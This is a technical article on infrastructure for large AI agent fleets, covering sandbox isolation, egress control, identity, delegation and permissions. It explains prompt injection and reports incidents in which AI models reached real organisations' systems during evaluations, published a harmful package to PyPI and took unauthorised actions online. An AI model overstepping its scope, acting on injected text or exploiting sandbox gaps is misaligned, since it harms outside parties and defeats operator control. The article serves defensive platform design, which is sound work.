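# Infrastructure for running many AI agents: identity, secrets, guardrails, logging, monitoring and cost control

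## What an agent fleet is, and what its platform has to do

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action until the task ends. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and carry out research. When an organisation has only a few agents, the person who started each one can look after it. An organisation with hundreds or thousands has a fleet, meaning all the agents that run on its shared infrastructure. That infrastructure has to give each agent a place to run, an identity, and controlled access to passwords and keys. It also has to limit what each agent may do and spend, and record what it does.

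### How an agent works

The model inside an agent only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message itself. A separate program, the harness, calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow one task through it.

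Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, its introductory file. The harness assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools and their parameters, the folders the agent may write to, the current folder and, last, the user's request. It sends the prompt to the service that hosts the model. The service splits the text into tokens, the units (often a word or part of a word) that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for. The model then produces new tokens that form either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action. In this case, the model returns a tool call for a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the tool call and the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The next tool calls might edit the file and then check the edit. The loop stops when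 the model returns a message and no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens. A session is one run of one agent on one task, from start to finish.

Since the model acts only through the harness, whoever controls the harness and the services behind it can stop, change or record an action before it takes effect. The harness also strongly affects how well the agent works. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing what surrounds the model while leaving the model itself the same.

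Codex resends the full history with every call. OpenAI's interface has an option that would avoid some of this, but Codex doesn't use it, so that each request is self-contained and OpenAI doesn't have to store the conversations of customers who forbid it. The history can't grow indefinitely because every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined that it can use in one call. When a session passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. Other harnesses drop the oldest material. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail in use, warns that this can discard early but important instructions, and that models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long context even when everything fits. A rule that exists only in the prompt may therefore have little effect on the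 agent after a few hours.

### Tools from outside, and text from strangers

Some tools come with the harness. Organisations usually add others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and publishes each one's name, description and parameters, such as the latitude and longitude for the weather tool in Bolin's example. Any harness that supports MCP can use these tools without a custom connector for each. Zhou and colleagues describe such protocols as machine-readable contracts for finding tools, calling them and managing permissions.

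Tool calls can be unsafe even when they follow a standard format. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent's code and commands, but the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits. A server can also change its list of tools during a session, so a security team cannot assume that its agents have the same tools as when it approved the server. Wang and colleagues add that a misconfigured server can produce failed, unintended or unsafe actions.

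Whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's request. If the tool fetched a web page or a customer's e-mail, a stranger wrote part of what the model reads next. Prompt injection is text in such material that steers an agent to do what its user did not ask, such as a line in a support ticket that tells any agent reading it to forward the customer's records. OpenAI's interface gives each message a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) to indicate how much weight its content should have. This helps somewhat, but a model can still give content the wrong weight. Wang and colleagues point out that prompt injection can take an agent outside its authorised scope without any internal malfunction, and they connect the danger to agents that hold more privileges than they need.

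### What a platform is, and what agents change

Platform engineering is the practice of having one team build shared services that other teams use. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for cloud software, counts people, processes and policies as part of the platform, along with the technology. It considers every organisation to have a platform already, even if it is only documentation on how to use outside services. The practice addresses problems that arose when companies let each product team run its own software. In its white paper on platforms, CNCF acknowledges the value of that autonomy but says it also brought costs, security risks and inefficiencies.

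*From Primitives to Golden Paths in the Agentic Era*, a practitioner's account of building an internal platform for agents, describes a shared model gateway that every model call passes through. The development teams have no provider keys to manage or leak. When a provider retires a model, the platform team handles the change in one place. The gateway also attributes costs automatically.

According to the same account, ordinary platforms are designed for services that keep no state, requests that finish quickly and clear boundaries of ownership, and agents violate all three assumptions. A single model call may keep no state, but the session around it accumulates a lot of it.

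A conventional service follows the logic its programmers wrote, whereas an agent chooses each action from those its tools allow, so the same request may lead to a different sequence of actions the next time. Wang and colleagues argue that existing operations methods therefore only partly carry over to agents, because software that searches logs for abnormal patterns can miss an agent that carries out a bad plan without producing an error message. A finished session is also weak evidence of success, since a coding agent can finish building a program that still has bugs.

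Agents also take on long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, that Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks that would take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours. The agent's own running time may be quite different. But even in a session of two or three hours, a machine can fail, a credential can expire and the user can leave.

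An agent also acts on its user's authority, so it can read a sales database for an analyst because the analyst is allowed to read it. The platform has to decide whether a given user may take a given action through a particular agent and tool, and *From Primitives to Golden Paths in the Agentic Era* lists authorisation along such chains as an unsolved problem. If the agent also reads text from strangers, an outsider may in effect get to use the analyst's permissions.

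### How large fleets are

Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026, according to a company post from September cited by Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives "over 30,000" from the same post. Anthropic also analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August. If the same 30,000 agents made those decisions, each averaged at least 45 an hour.

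These counts are a developer's own, and a company that builds the models is not a typical user of them. Public code gives a wider view, but it combines the work of many organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to code) a week, or 4.5 per cent of all public commits on the code-hosting site GitHub.

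Many other organisations could not give a reliable number. Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents* cites IBM research in which fewer than one in five organisations kept a complete, current inventory of their AI systems. The article announces a product that makes such inventories, so the figure calls for some caution, but the article's explanation that most agent platforms can detect only the agents built on them is believable.

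### An example fleet

An organisation well below Anthropic's scale might run 10,000 agent sessions a day, each with 50 model calls and 50 tool calls. (The last model call in a session produces no tool call, so one earlier model call must produce two.) The first model call has 10,000 tokens of context, made up of instructions, tool descriptions and the task. Each later call adds 2,000 tokens of model output and tool results.

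Because every call resends the context, the first call processes 10,000 input tokens, the second 12,000, the third 14,000, and the fiftieth 10,000 + 49 × 2,000 = 108,000. The sum over the session is

50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (50 × 49 / 2) = 2,950,000 input tokens.

Only the 108,000 tokens in the last call are distinct. The model processes each of them about 27 times on average.

| | One session | The fleet in a day |
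|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 50 | 500,000 |
| Tool calls | 50 | 500,000 |
| Input tokens processed | 2.95 million | 29.5 billion |
| Distinct input tokens, counted per session | 108,000 | 1.08 billion |

The second term in the sum grows with the square of the number of steps. A session of 100 steps processes 10.9 million input tokens, 3.7 times as many as a session of 50. Providers reduce the computation with prompt caching, which reuses earlier work for the part of a prompt that exactly matches the start of a previous one. Bolin explains that with cache hits, the work of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the session rather than its square. The financial saving depends on the provider's prices.

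At the pace of Anthropic's agents, 50 tool calls would take a little over an hour, and between 400 and 500 of the example fleet's sessions would be running at any moment. These estimates are rough because a "decision" in Anthropic's count may not equal one tool call.

### What changes with number

One person can read along with one agent, but a fleet produces too much to read. Spending five minutes on each of the 10,000 daily sessions would take 833 hours a day, or about 104 people on eight-hour shifts, and five minutes is little time for a record with as much text as a novel. Anthropic instead has its systems flag roughly 100,000 session transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a human, according to Raj. Slow detection can also be harmful. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according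 to Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*. The example fleet would make about 42,000 tool calls in that time.

Ten thousand sessions with the same model, prompt and harness are liable to make the same mistake, whereas employees' mistakes vary more. Codex had a small fault of this kind when its first version of MCP support failed to list tools in a consistent order, which caused cache misses because caching needs an exact repeat. A fault like that can make sessions more expensive wherever the same code runs, without making any task fail. Rare faults are harder to find before release. If a new instruction goes wrong in one session in 200, a trial of 50 sessions has a 78 per cent chance of missing the fault, but the example fleet would meet it about 50 times a day after release. Problems can also spread between agents that pass work to one another.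 Wang and colleagues describe how a compromised agent may cause others to take unauthorised actions.

Small additions to a prompt become expensive across a fleet. If each session resends an extra 1,000 tokens of standing instructions 50 times, the fleet processes 500 million more input tokens a day. Some sessions also fail to stop. Wang and colleagues report agents that keep delegating a task to subagents until they reach a depth limit or a timeout. A person at a keyboard would probably notice and close the window, but nobody is watching an unattended fleet, so the limit has to be set beforehand.

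The platform therefore has these functions:

- Execution: run each session in a sandbox, with the harness and the log kept apart from it.
- Identity: establish which agent is acting, and on whose authority.
- Secrets: let agents use passwords, keys and other credentials without holding them.
- Guardrails: check actions before they take effect, and block, change or hold some of them.
- Records: keep an account of each session that investigators can rely on later.
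- Monitoring: find unexpected behaviour in one session or across many.
- Cost control: measure what each session consumes, and cap it.
- Releases: change models, prompts and tools without breaking the whole fleet at once.
- Stopping: pause agents, withdraw their access and deal with incidents.

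## Separating the model loop, the log and the place where code runs

The simplest way to run an agent is to put everything it needs in one place. Anthropic first built Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers, this way and later separated the parts. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes both designs, and most of the second is a response to problems with the first.

### Everything in one container

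A container is a set of processes with its own view of files and the network, so it looks like a separate computer to the programs inside it. In the first version of Managed Agents, a single container held the harness, the session log, and the files and commands the agent was working with. This let the agent edit files directly, and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services.

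A session could not outlive its container. If the container failed, the session was lost, and if it stopped responding, engineers had to revive it. From outside, they could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find out more, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container, which often also held a customer's data. Anthropic says it essentially "lacked the ability to debug".

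The harness was also built on the assumption that whatever the agent worked on was in the container with it. Customers who wanted an agent to work inside a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. Code the model wrote ran in the same container as the session's credentials, so a successful prompt injection could get at them.

### The separated design

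In the second design the harness, the session log and the sandbox run apart from one another and communicate through a few calls. (Anthropic uses "session" for the log itself, which explains some of the names.)

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Sends a tool's name and input to a sandbox or other tool, and returns text |
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
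| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `getSession(id)` | Fetches the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |

Suppose one of the example fleet's sessions has made 25 model calls, and its sandbox dies while running tests. The harness, which is waiting for `execute` to return, gets a failure instead and passes it to the model as an ordinary tool error, as it would with a mistyped command. If the model tries again, `provision` sets up a fresh sandbox and the session continues. The conversation is intact, but the agent has probably lost its unsaved files. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says that the service saves a container's state when its session goes idle, which wouldn't cover work done since then. An agent that commits its changes to a repository every few steps would lose less work.

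If the harness fails after the 25th call, nothing in it needs to be recovered, because it has written each event to the log with `emitEvent`. The platform starts a new harness with `wake`, and the new harness reads the log through `getSession` and continues from the last event. It sends the 60,000 tokens of the 26th call, which the original harness would have sent anyway. Under the old design, the fleet would have had to restart the session, even though the first 25 calls had already processed 850,000 input tokens.

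The harness can still fail after an agent acts but before the log records the action. If the agent had ordered a replacement part, the new harness would have no evidence that the order went through, and the agent might place it again. Fussell (2026), in *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run*, argues that platforms therefore need durable execution, a way of resuming work without duplicating actions, as well as a way to restore an agent's sandbox. A common method is to log the intended action with a unique number before requesting it, and have the receiving service refuse a second request with the same number. This works for services that the organisation controls or that already support it. For other services, the agent should check whether the action happened before repeating it.

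The separate log also makes it safer to shorten the history in a long session. If a discarded detail is needed later, the harness can call `getEvents` to fetch any part of the log.

Separation also made the service respond faster. Previously, every session had to wait for its container to start and copy in the code repository, even if the agent never ran a command. In the new design, the model can start work at once. Anthropic reports that the time to first token, the delay between accepting a task and producing the first piece of output, fell by roughly 60 per cent at the median and by over 90 per cent at the 95th percentile. These figures come from the company's own testing, and it gives no times in seconds. They cover only the start of a session, which matters to a person waiting at a screen but makes little difference to an unattended session of an hour or more.

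Since the harness no longer depends on where the sandbox is, the sandbox can be in the customer's own network. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes this option, in which Anthropic keeps the harness while code runs and files stay on the customer's side. However, if the agent prints part of a file, that part is sent to the model with the next prompt.

### What isolation means

Moving the harness out of the container protects the session when the container dies, but the platform still needs isolation to limit what code in the container can reach.

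A sandbox is isolated from another system when code in the sandbox cannot change that system or reveal what it contains. Complete isolation would be useless because the agent's work could never leave the sandbox. In practice, the operator opens certain channels, and isolation means that there are no others. Calling a sandbox "isolated" is therefore incomplete without naming the other system and listing the open channels. For example, a sandbox may be well isolated from the machine it runs on but not at all from the internet.

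Isolation is also different from permission to act. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the documentation for its evaluation platform, distinguishes where an agent can go from what actions it takes. For example, an agent allowed to reach a payroll system can still pay the wrong person.

### Three ways to separate a sandbox from its host

The host is the machine that a sandbox runs on, and its kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs use system calls to access them through the kernel. The main isolation methods differ in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can access.

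Ordinary containers all use the host's kernel directly. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them. According to Superuser, an attacker who escapes from a container reaches the host's kernel and can move from there to other workloads in the cluster.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. It runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the system calls of the code in the container, and passes on only a filtered part of them to the host. This slows some things down. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, gives 2 to 5 milliseconds extra for each new network connection and 20 to 40 per cent extra for reading files in sequence. It considers both acceptable, since a model call takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. That seems right for an agent that mostly queries databases. A coding agent that compiles a large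 program reads thousands of files, and there the delay would be noticeable. *Sandlock* (2026) adds that some build tools depend on fine details of system calls that gVisor may not reproduce.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives each sandbox its own kernel on simulated hardware. To reach the host, an attacker would have to escape from the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware. Firecracker is a deliberately small monitor, and *Tracekit Box* puts its start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that Amazon uses Firecracker for its Lambda and Fargate services, and that several companies selling agent sandboxes use it too. It also cautions that security depends on the implementation as well as the architecture.

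Even Docker, the company best known for containers, has moved to microVMs for agents. In Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026), its president says that containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand". He was launching a product that provides stronger isolation, but his technical point is consistent with the other accounts.

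Memory is the largest expense. Kubernetes' *High-Density Agent Sandbox on GKE with Local SSD Swap* reports how many sandboxes, each running a web browser, fit on a machine with 8 virtual processors and 30 GB of memory, with a fast disk holding whatever did not fit in memory. The last column applies these results to 500 simultaneous sessions, the upper estimate for the example fleet.

| Method | Shared with the host | Start-up | Browser sandboxes per machine | Machines for 500 sessions |
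|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The kernel | About 1 second under Kubernetes | 200 | 3 |
| gVisor | The kernel, behind a filtering second kernel | The same, plus gVisor's own start | 160 | 4 |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine monitor and the hardware | Low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker alone | 20 or 50, depending on the monitor | 25 or 10 |

The microVM figures come from Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine, not from Firecracker. The test hosts were also virtual machines, and nesting virtual machines adds overhead, so physical hosts might do better. Running at the maximums can also mean long waits. When 200 ordinary containers started together, the 99th-percentile wait for a working browser was 268 seconds, compared with 58 seconds for 120 containers.

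Still, the gap between 4 machines and 10 is small for an organisation that pays for 29.5 billion input tokens a day, so cost is a weak reason to choose a shared kernel for a fleet of this size. It is a better reason at a hundred times the size, or where the code is short and harmless. For short programs, *Sandlock* argues that setting up a container or microVM is disproportionate when the Python code runs for 50 milliseconds. It instead restricts an ordinary process with features already in the Linux kernel, and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. A platform that keeps one sandbox for a whole session gains little from this, because it starts the sandbox only once.

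### Agent sandboxes on Kubernetes

Many organisations already run their software on Kubernetes, which places containers on a cluster of machines and replaces any that fail. Its smallest unit is a pod, one or more containers that run together. Kubernetes was built around services with many identical copies, any of which can answer a request. An agent's sandbox has only one copy, accumulates files, and sits idle for long periods. According to a Kubernetes post (2026), operators could approximate such a sandbox by combining three existing objects for every agent, but managing thousands of these sets would be a nightmare.

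The Kubernetes project offers Agent Sandbox, which adds a single object with a stable name, storage that survives restarts, and the ability to pause and resume. Kubernetes' *Overview* calls it an orchestrator, which leaves isolation to a runtime such as gVisor or Kata Containers. A team can therefore install Agent Sandbox and still run its agents in ordinary containers.

A new pod takes about a second to start. To avoid the wait, Agent Sandbox can keep a warm pool of running sandboxes and assign one on request. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, claim that Google's version can allocate 300 sandboxes a second in one cluster, 90 per cent of them within 200 milliseconds. Google sells this service, and the figure is for a burst. Kubernetes' *Performance Assessment* reports that a single pool can refill at only about 70 to 85 sandboxes a second, so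 at the advertised rate a pool of 1,000 would be empty after roughly five seconds.

This would not affect the example fleet. Its ten thousand sessions a day would require one new sandbox every 8.6 seconds on average. Even creating a new sandbox for each of its 500,000 daily tool calls would require only about six a second.

Idle time is a bigger problem. If an agent runs a 5-second command every 80 seconds, its sandbox holds memory for the other 75 seconds while idle. Google's service can suspend an idle sandbox and resume it "in seconds", which is worthwhile when a user goes to lunch but too slow between two tool calls. Royal and Hockin introduced Agent Substrate, a newer open-source project, for the gaps between tool calls. It moves agents on and off machines that are already running and bypasses parts of Kubernetes that can't keep up. *Agent sandboxing* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Google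 was still making the same case for it in November 2026.

### Control over outgoing traffic

None of these methods helps much if the sandbox has an open connection to the internet. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, grouped into three incidents, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the sandbox.

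The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. On 27 July it reported the three organisations' security problem to Irregular and to the two organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything.

A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run. A random 1 per cent sample of those 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. Trying to open a connection from inside the environment before the first run would have exposed the fault.

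Egress control usually blocks all outbound traffic except to named destinations. METR's platform does this. By default, a sandbox can reach only the other parts of the same task and the service that looks up their addresses. In the strict setting, whoever sets up the evaluation lists each permitted host by its exact name. On most types of sandbox, the traffic then goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot change the rules. The proxy normally accepts only read requests, so an agent can, for example, copy a repository from GitHub but can't push changes to it. The harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no route to the model.

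An allowlist restricts little if its entries are broad. Docker's *Security model* warns that its default list contains broad patterns, including one that covers a great many Google services unrelated to AI. An agent can also send information to an allowed host. METR says that some of its network settings don't stop an agent from uploading data to a permitted package index, and that limiting the type of request doesn't limit what data the agent can put in the request's address.

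### Checking that a sandbox is sealed

A cluster does not always do what its configuration files specify. The Kubernetes instructions for running Agent Sandbox on Microsoft's cloud warn that clusters without a policy engine "silently ignore" the network policy, so traffic it should block still gets through. METR similarly warns that at its standard setting, a task that names no runtime may get an ordinary container, so staff should not assume that gVisor is in use.

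Some errors are easy to catch when the platform creates the sandbox. In another Kubernetes example, the cluster rejects any sandbox whose definition doesn't specify gVisor. This stops anyone from leaving gVisor out by mistake, but it too checks only the configuration and doesn't test whether the sandbox actually isolates the code.

After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the network configuration before each evaluation. It also asked them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision and without internet access, and to report any escape. According to METR's documentation, its platform does not yet run this kind of check automatically, and METR asks staff to inspect the final list of permitted hosts before sensitive runs.

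A full escape test before every session would be excessive for an ordinary fleet, but a connection test is reasonable. A short program in each new sandbox can try to connect to a few addresses that should be unreachable and one that should work, and the platform can discard any sandbox that fails. If the test runs while the sandbox is in the warm pool, no user waits for it. At one second each, 10,000 tests a day take less than three hours of sandbox time.

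Anthropic's later review suggests that such checks deserve at least as much attention as the choice of runtime. Monitors reviewing recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking the boundary of the company's own sandbox tooling. They did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. In the OpenAI incident, by contrast, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability.

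### Two sandboxes and a shared package store

Two sandboxes that run in separate microVMs with no network route between them are still not fully isolated if both can publish software to the same internal package store and install from it. One sandbox can publish a package containing code or data, and the other can install it.

Two sandboxes that share a writable package store are not isolated from each other. If the first agent publishes a changed version of a package and the second installs it, code from the first sandbox runs in the second. An operator who connects each sandbox to the store also opens an unlisted channel between the sandboxes. With 500 sandboxes running, a single writable store connects all 124,750 pairs, even though no pair has a direct link.

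Docker's documentation describes a real example of this. Its sandboxes cannot communicate with each other over the network, but they can share a store of skills, which are instructions and scripts for agents. A sandbox with permission to write to the store can alter what an agent in another sandbox later reads or runs. Read-only access prevents a sandbox from influencing others this way but does not protect it from them. Docker therefore places all the participating sandboxes "in the same trust boundary".

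One of Anthropic's three incidents followed the same route over the public internet. A model mistook PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for part of the exercise and published a harmful package there. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had no information about, whose scanner automatically installed new packages.

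Package stores are the most obvious link between sandboxes, but build caches, code repositories, ticket queues, databases and MCP servers that keep notes can also carry something from one sandbox to another. To find these links, a platform team can list every service that two sandboxes both reach and check whether one can write something there that the other will later read or run. If so, the team can make the service read-only for agents and send new packages through a separate build and review. It can also give each session its own copy. If agents need to share the material, it is more accurate to treat them as one group and consider the permissions of the whole group.

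The same test applies to the boundary between a sandbox and a developer's computer. When Docker's sandbox shares a working folder directly, the agent can change files that the developer's tools run automatically, and some of these files do not appear in the usual list of changes.

### Does isolation make agents less useful?

A boundary that blocks something the task requires can create a risk of its own. METR lists many programs that fail behind its proxy, including ssh, Java clients that ignore the proxy settings, and browsers opening secure pages. An agent that meets such a failure may waste an hour on it, or do something worse. Anthropic warns that when agents can't complete a task, they often look for other ways to do it, which makes them more likely to leave the intended scope.

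But a strong boundary also lets the operator relax the rules inside it. In Docker's sandboxes the agent has full administrator rights and can install what it likes and run containers, because any damage stays in a microVM that the operator can throw away. On a developer's laptop, someone would need to approve many of those steps. Most coding tasks need access to a code host, a package index and perhaps some documentation, and the platform team can check the log of refused requests for anything it forgot to allow.

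The objection is much stronger for agents that do research on the open web, since nobody can list the sites in advance. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after its testers deliberately gave it access, and no egress rule was at fault. For such tests, Anthropic advises checking whether the evaluators can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

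Another option is to divide the work between two sandboxes, one that can browse but holds no private data and one that holds the private data but cannot browse. *Sandlock* supports stages with different restrictions that pass data to one another. The findings passed to the second sandbox may still contain a prompt injection, so that sandbox should have no way to send the private data out.

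## Identity: which agent acted, and on whose authority

An agent in a sandbox with sound egress rules can still reach some services, such as a code repository or a payroll database. To accept or reject each request, those services need to identify which agent sent it and on whose behalf. Often they can't, because the agent uses its user's account or one it shares with other programs.

### Identity, credential, permission and delegation

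Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug in repository A for a user called Maya. The repository needs four separate pieces of information:

| Notion | What it settles | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is acting | The coding agent |
| Credential | What proves it | A signed document that soon expires |
| Permission | What it may do | Read and write repository A |
| Delegation | For whom it acts | Maya |

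Someone who steals an agent's credential can impersonate the agent, and an agent with a valid identity may still have no permission to do anything.

A service account is an account for programs instead of a person. If the whole example fleet reaches its repositories through one shared service account, the repository still receives a credential and can look up permissions, but identity and delegation are lost. The repository's log has the same name beside every change, so nobody can tell from it which agent made the change or which user wanted it. The account also needs every permission that any of the agents needs. If one agent misbehaves, the operator can shut down its sandbox, but that doesn't help if someone has already copied the credential. At the repository, the operator can only disable the account or replace its password, which cuts off all 400 to 500 running sessions.

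A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that shared service accounts, passwords and fixed API keys were among the most common ways for agents to log in. An API key is a string that a program sends to use a service. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards institute, points out that such a key doesn't prove identity, since anyone who has it can use it.

### How a program proves what it is

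A program that proves its identity with a password needs somewhere to keep the password, and an attacker can look there too. Workload identity avoids this by having the infrastructure vouch for the program. SPIFFE is an open standard for it, and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE, an implementation with a central server and a small helper program on every machine. (The documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it contains no language model.) For the coding agent, the steps are:

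1. An operator registers the coding agent with the server. The entry gives its identity and the properties that a program must have to receive it, such as the Kubernetes account it runs under.
2. The helper proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it sends the server a document that Amazon issued to the machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
3. The server sends the helper the entries that apply to that machine and signs an identity document for each. The helper keeps these ready.
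4. The agent's harness asks the helper for its identity, without sending a password.
5. The helper finds out from the machine's kernel which process made the request, and looks up that process's properties in the kernel and in Kubernetes.
6. If the properties match an entry, the helper hands over the identity document.

The document is either a certificate with a matching private key, or a signed text called a JSON Web Token (JWT). SPIFFE recommends the certificate wherever possible, because someone who intercepts a JWT can reuse it to impersonate the program. Both are short-lived because a stolen key is useless after it expires, according to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*.

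The harness should make the request from outside the sandbox. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, requires that the model never have access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could make it disclose them.

The properties in step 5 describe a process and where it runs. They don't normally include the prompt, so someone could rewrite the agent's instructions without changing its identity. Two sessions that run the same harness under the same Kubernetes account also get the same identity.

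The platform could tell sessions apart by registering each one separately, which for the example fleet means a new entry every 8.6 seconds. A simpler option is to keep one identity for each kind of agent and add a session number to every access token and log entry. Sessions of the same kind of agent would then share an identity, so services must be able to refuse a session number to cut off a single session. The question isn't settled, and Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or depend on the task.

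### Acting for a user, or as the user

Workload identity covers the agent but not the user, Maya. For the user, most systems rely on OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service on someone's behalf. An authorization server issues access tokens, which the program presents to the service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an extension that lets a program trade its credentials for a new one suited to the next service.

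To fix the bug, the harness sends the authorization server two credentials, a `subject_token` that represents Maya and an `actor_token` that represents the agent. It also states which service it wants to use and what access it needs. The server checks both credentials, applies its policy and returns an access token with contents like these:

```
{
  "aud": "repository-service",
  "exp": 1790000900,
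  "scope": "repo-a:read repo-a:write",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
}
```

In the access token, `aud` identifies the service that may accept the token, and `exp` is the time the token expires. `scope` contains the permissions, `sub` identifies the user who delegated them, and `act` identifies the agent.

With impersonation, the `act` entry is missing, so the repository can't distinguish the agent from Maya. The authorization server can still limit the access token's scope and lifetime just as tightly. But the repository can't apply a rule meant only for agents, such as a ban on deleting branches, and it can't block this agent without also blocking Maya. An agent that runs on her laptop under her own login causes the same problem, and NIST adds that it usually gets all her access.

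A team can end up with impersonation by accident. The `actor_token` is optional, and a request without one can't produce delegation. Even when the harness sends it, the authorization server determines whether the issued token names both parties. A team should inspect an access token issued by its server before relying on its logs to tell agents from people.

The exchange also doesn't tie the new access token to the old credential. If Maya leaves the company and an administrator ends her login, the agent's access token may keep working until it expires, unless the organisation has built a way to pass the revocation on. The standard's example tokens last one minute and one hour. An agent working at the example fleet's pace could make about 45 tool calls in that hour.

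### Intersecting permissions

An agent working for a user shouldn't gain access that the user lacks, and it rarely needs all the access the user has. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a pattern called permission intersection, in which the agent can take an action only if both it and the user have permission.

| | Maya | Coding agent | Agent working for Maya | Its sub-agent |
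|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read B | No | Yes | No | No |
| Read payroll | Yes | No | No | No |

In set notation,

{read A, write A, read payroll} ∩ {read A, read B, write A} = {read A, write A}.

Maya can't use the agent to see repository B, and an attacker can't get payroll data from it through prompt injection. When the agent starts a sub-agent to find the faulty function, it passes on only read access to repository A, because the sub-agent doesn't need to write.

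Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) reports a working demonstration with an agent that summarises engineering and finance documents. A user with access to both departments can get both sets of documents through the agent, but the system refuses to issue a credential for a user with access only to human resources, because that user's permissions don't overlap with the agent's. For files in Amazon's storage service, Amazon limits a temporary login to permissions allowed by both a role and a narrower policy attached to the login, which lasted 15 minutes in the demonstration. Red Hat presents this as a backstop against bugs in its own code, but the protection is only partial because Red Hat's code writes the narrower policy, and a mistake there could give the agent anything up to the role's full permissions.

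The intersection also doesn't depend on the task. If Maya asks only for a summary of repository A, the agent can still write to it. Intersecting with a third set, the permissions the task needs, would solve this, but someone or something has to derive that set from a request in ordinary language. Kasselman and colleagues leave this step out of their draft. Booth and colleagues ask how to minimize an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

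### Credentials that holders can only narrow

With token exchange, the coding agent must return to the authorization server for a narrower access token for its sub-agent. Biscuit, an open credential format, lets the holder narrow a credential without contacting anyone. The issuer signs a first block that grants read and write access to A. The coding agent adds a signed block that limits the credential to reading, and gives the result to the sub-agent. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that a holder can always add another signed block but can't remove one without invalidating the signature. The repository checks the signatures with public keys, so it doesn't need to contact the issuer either.

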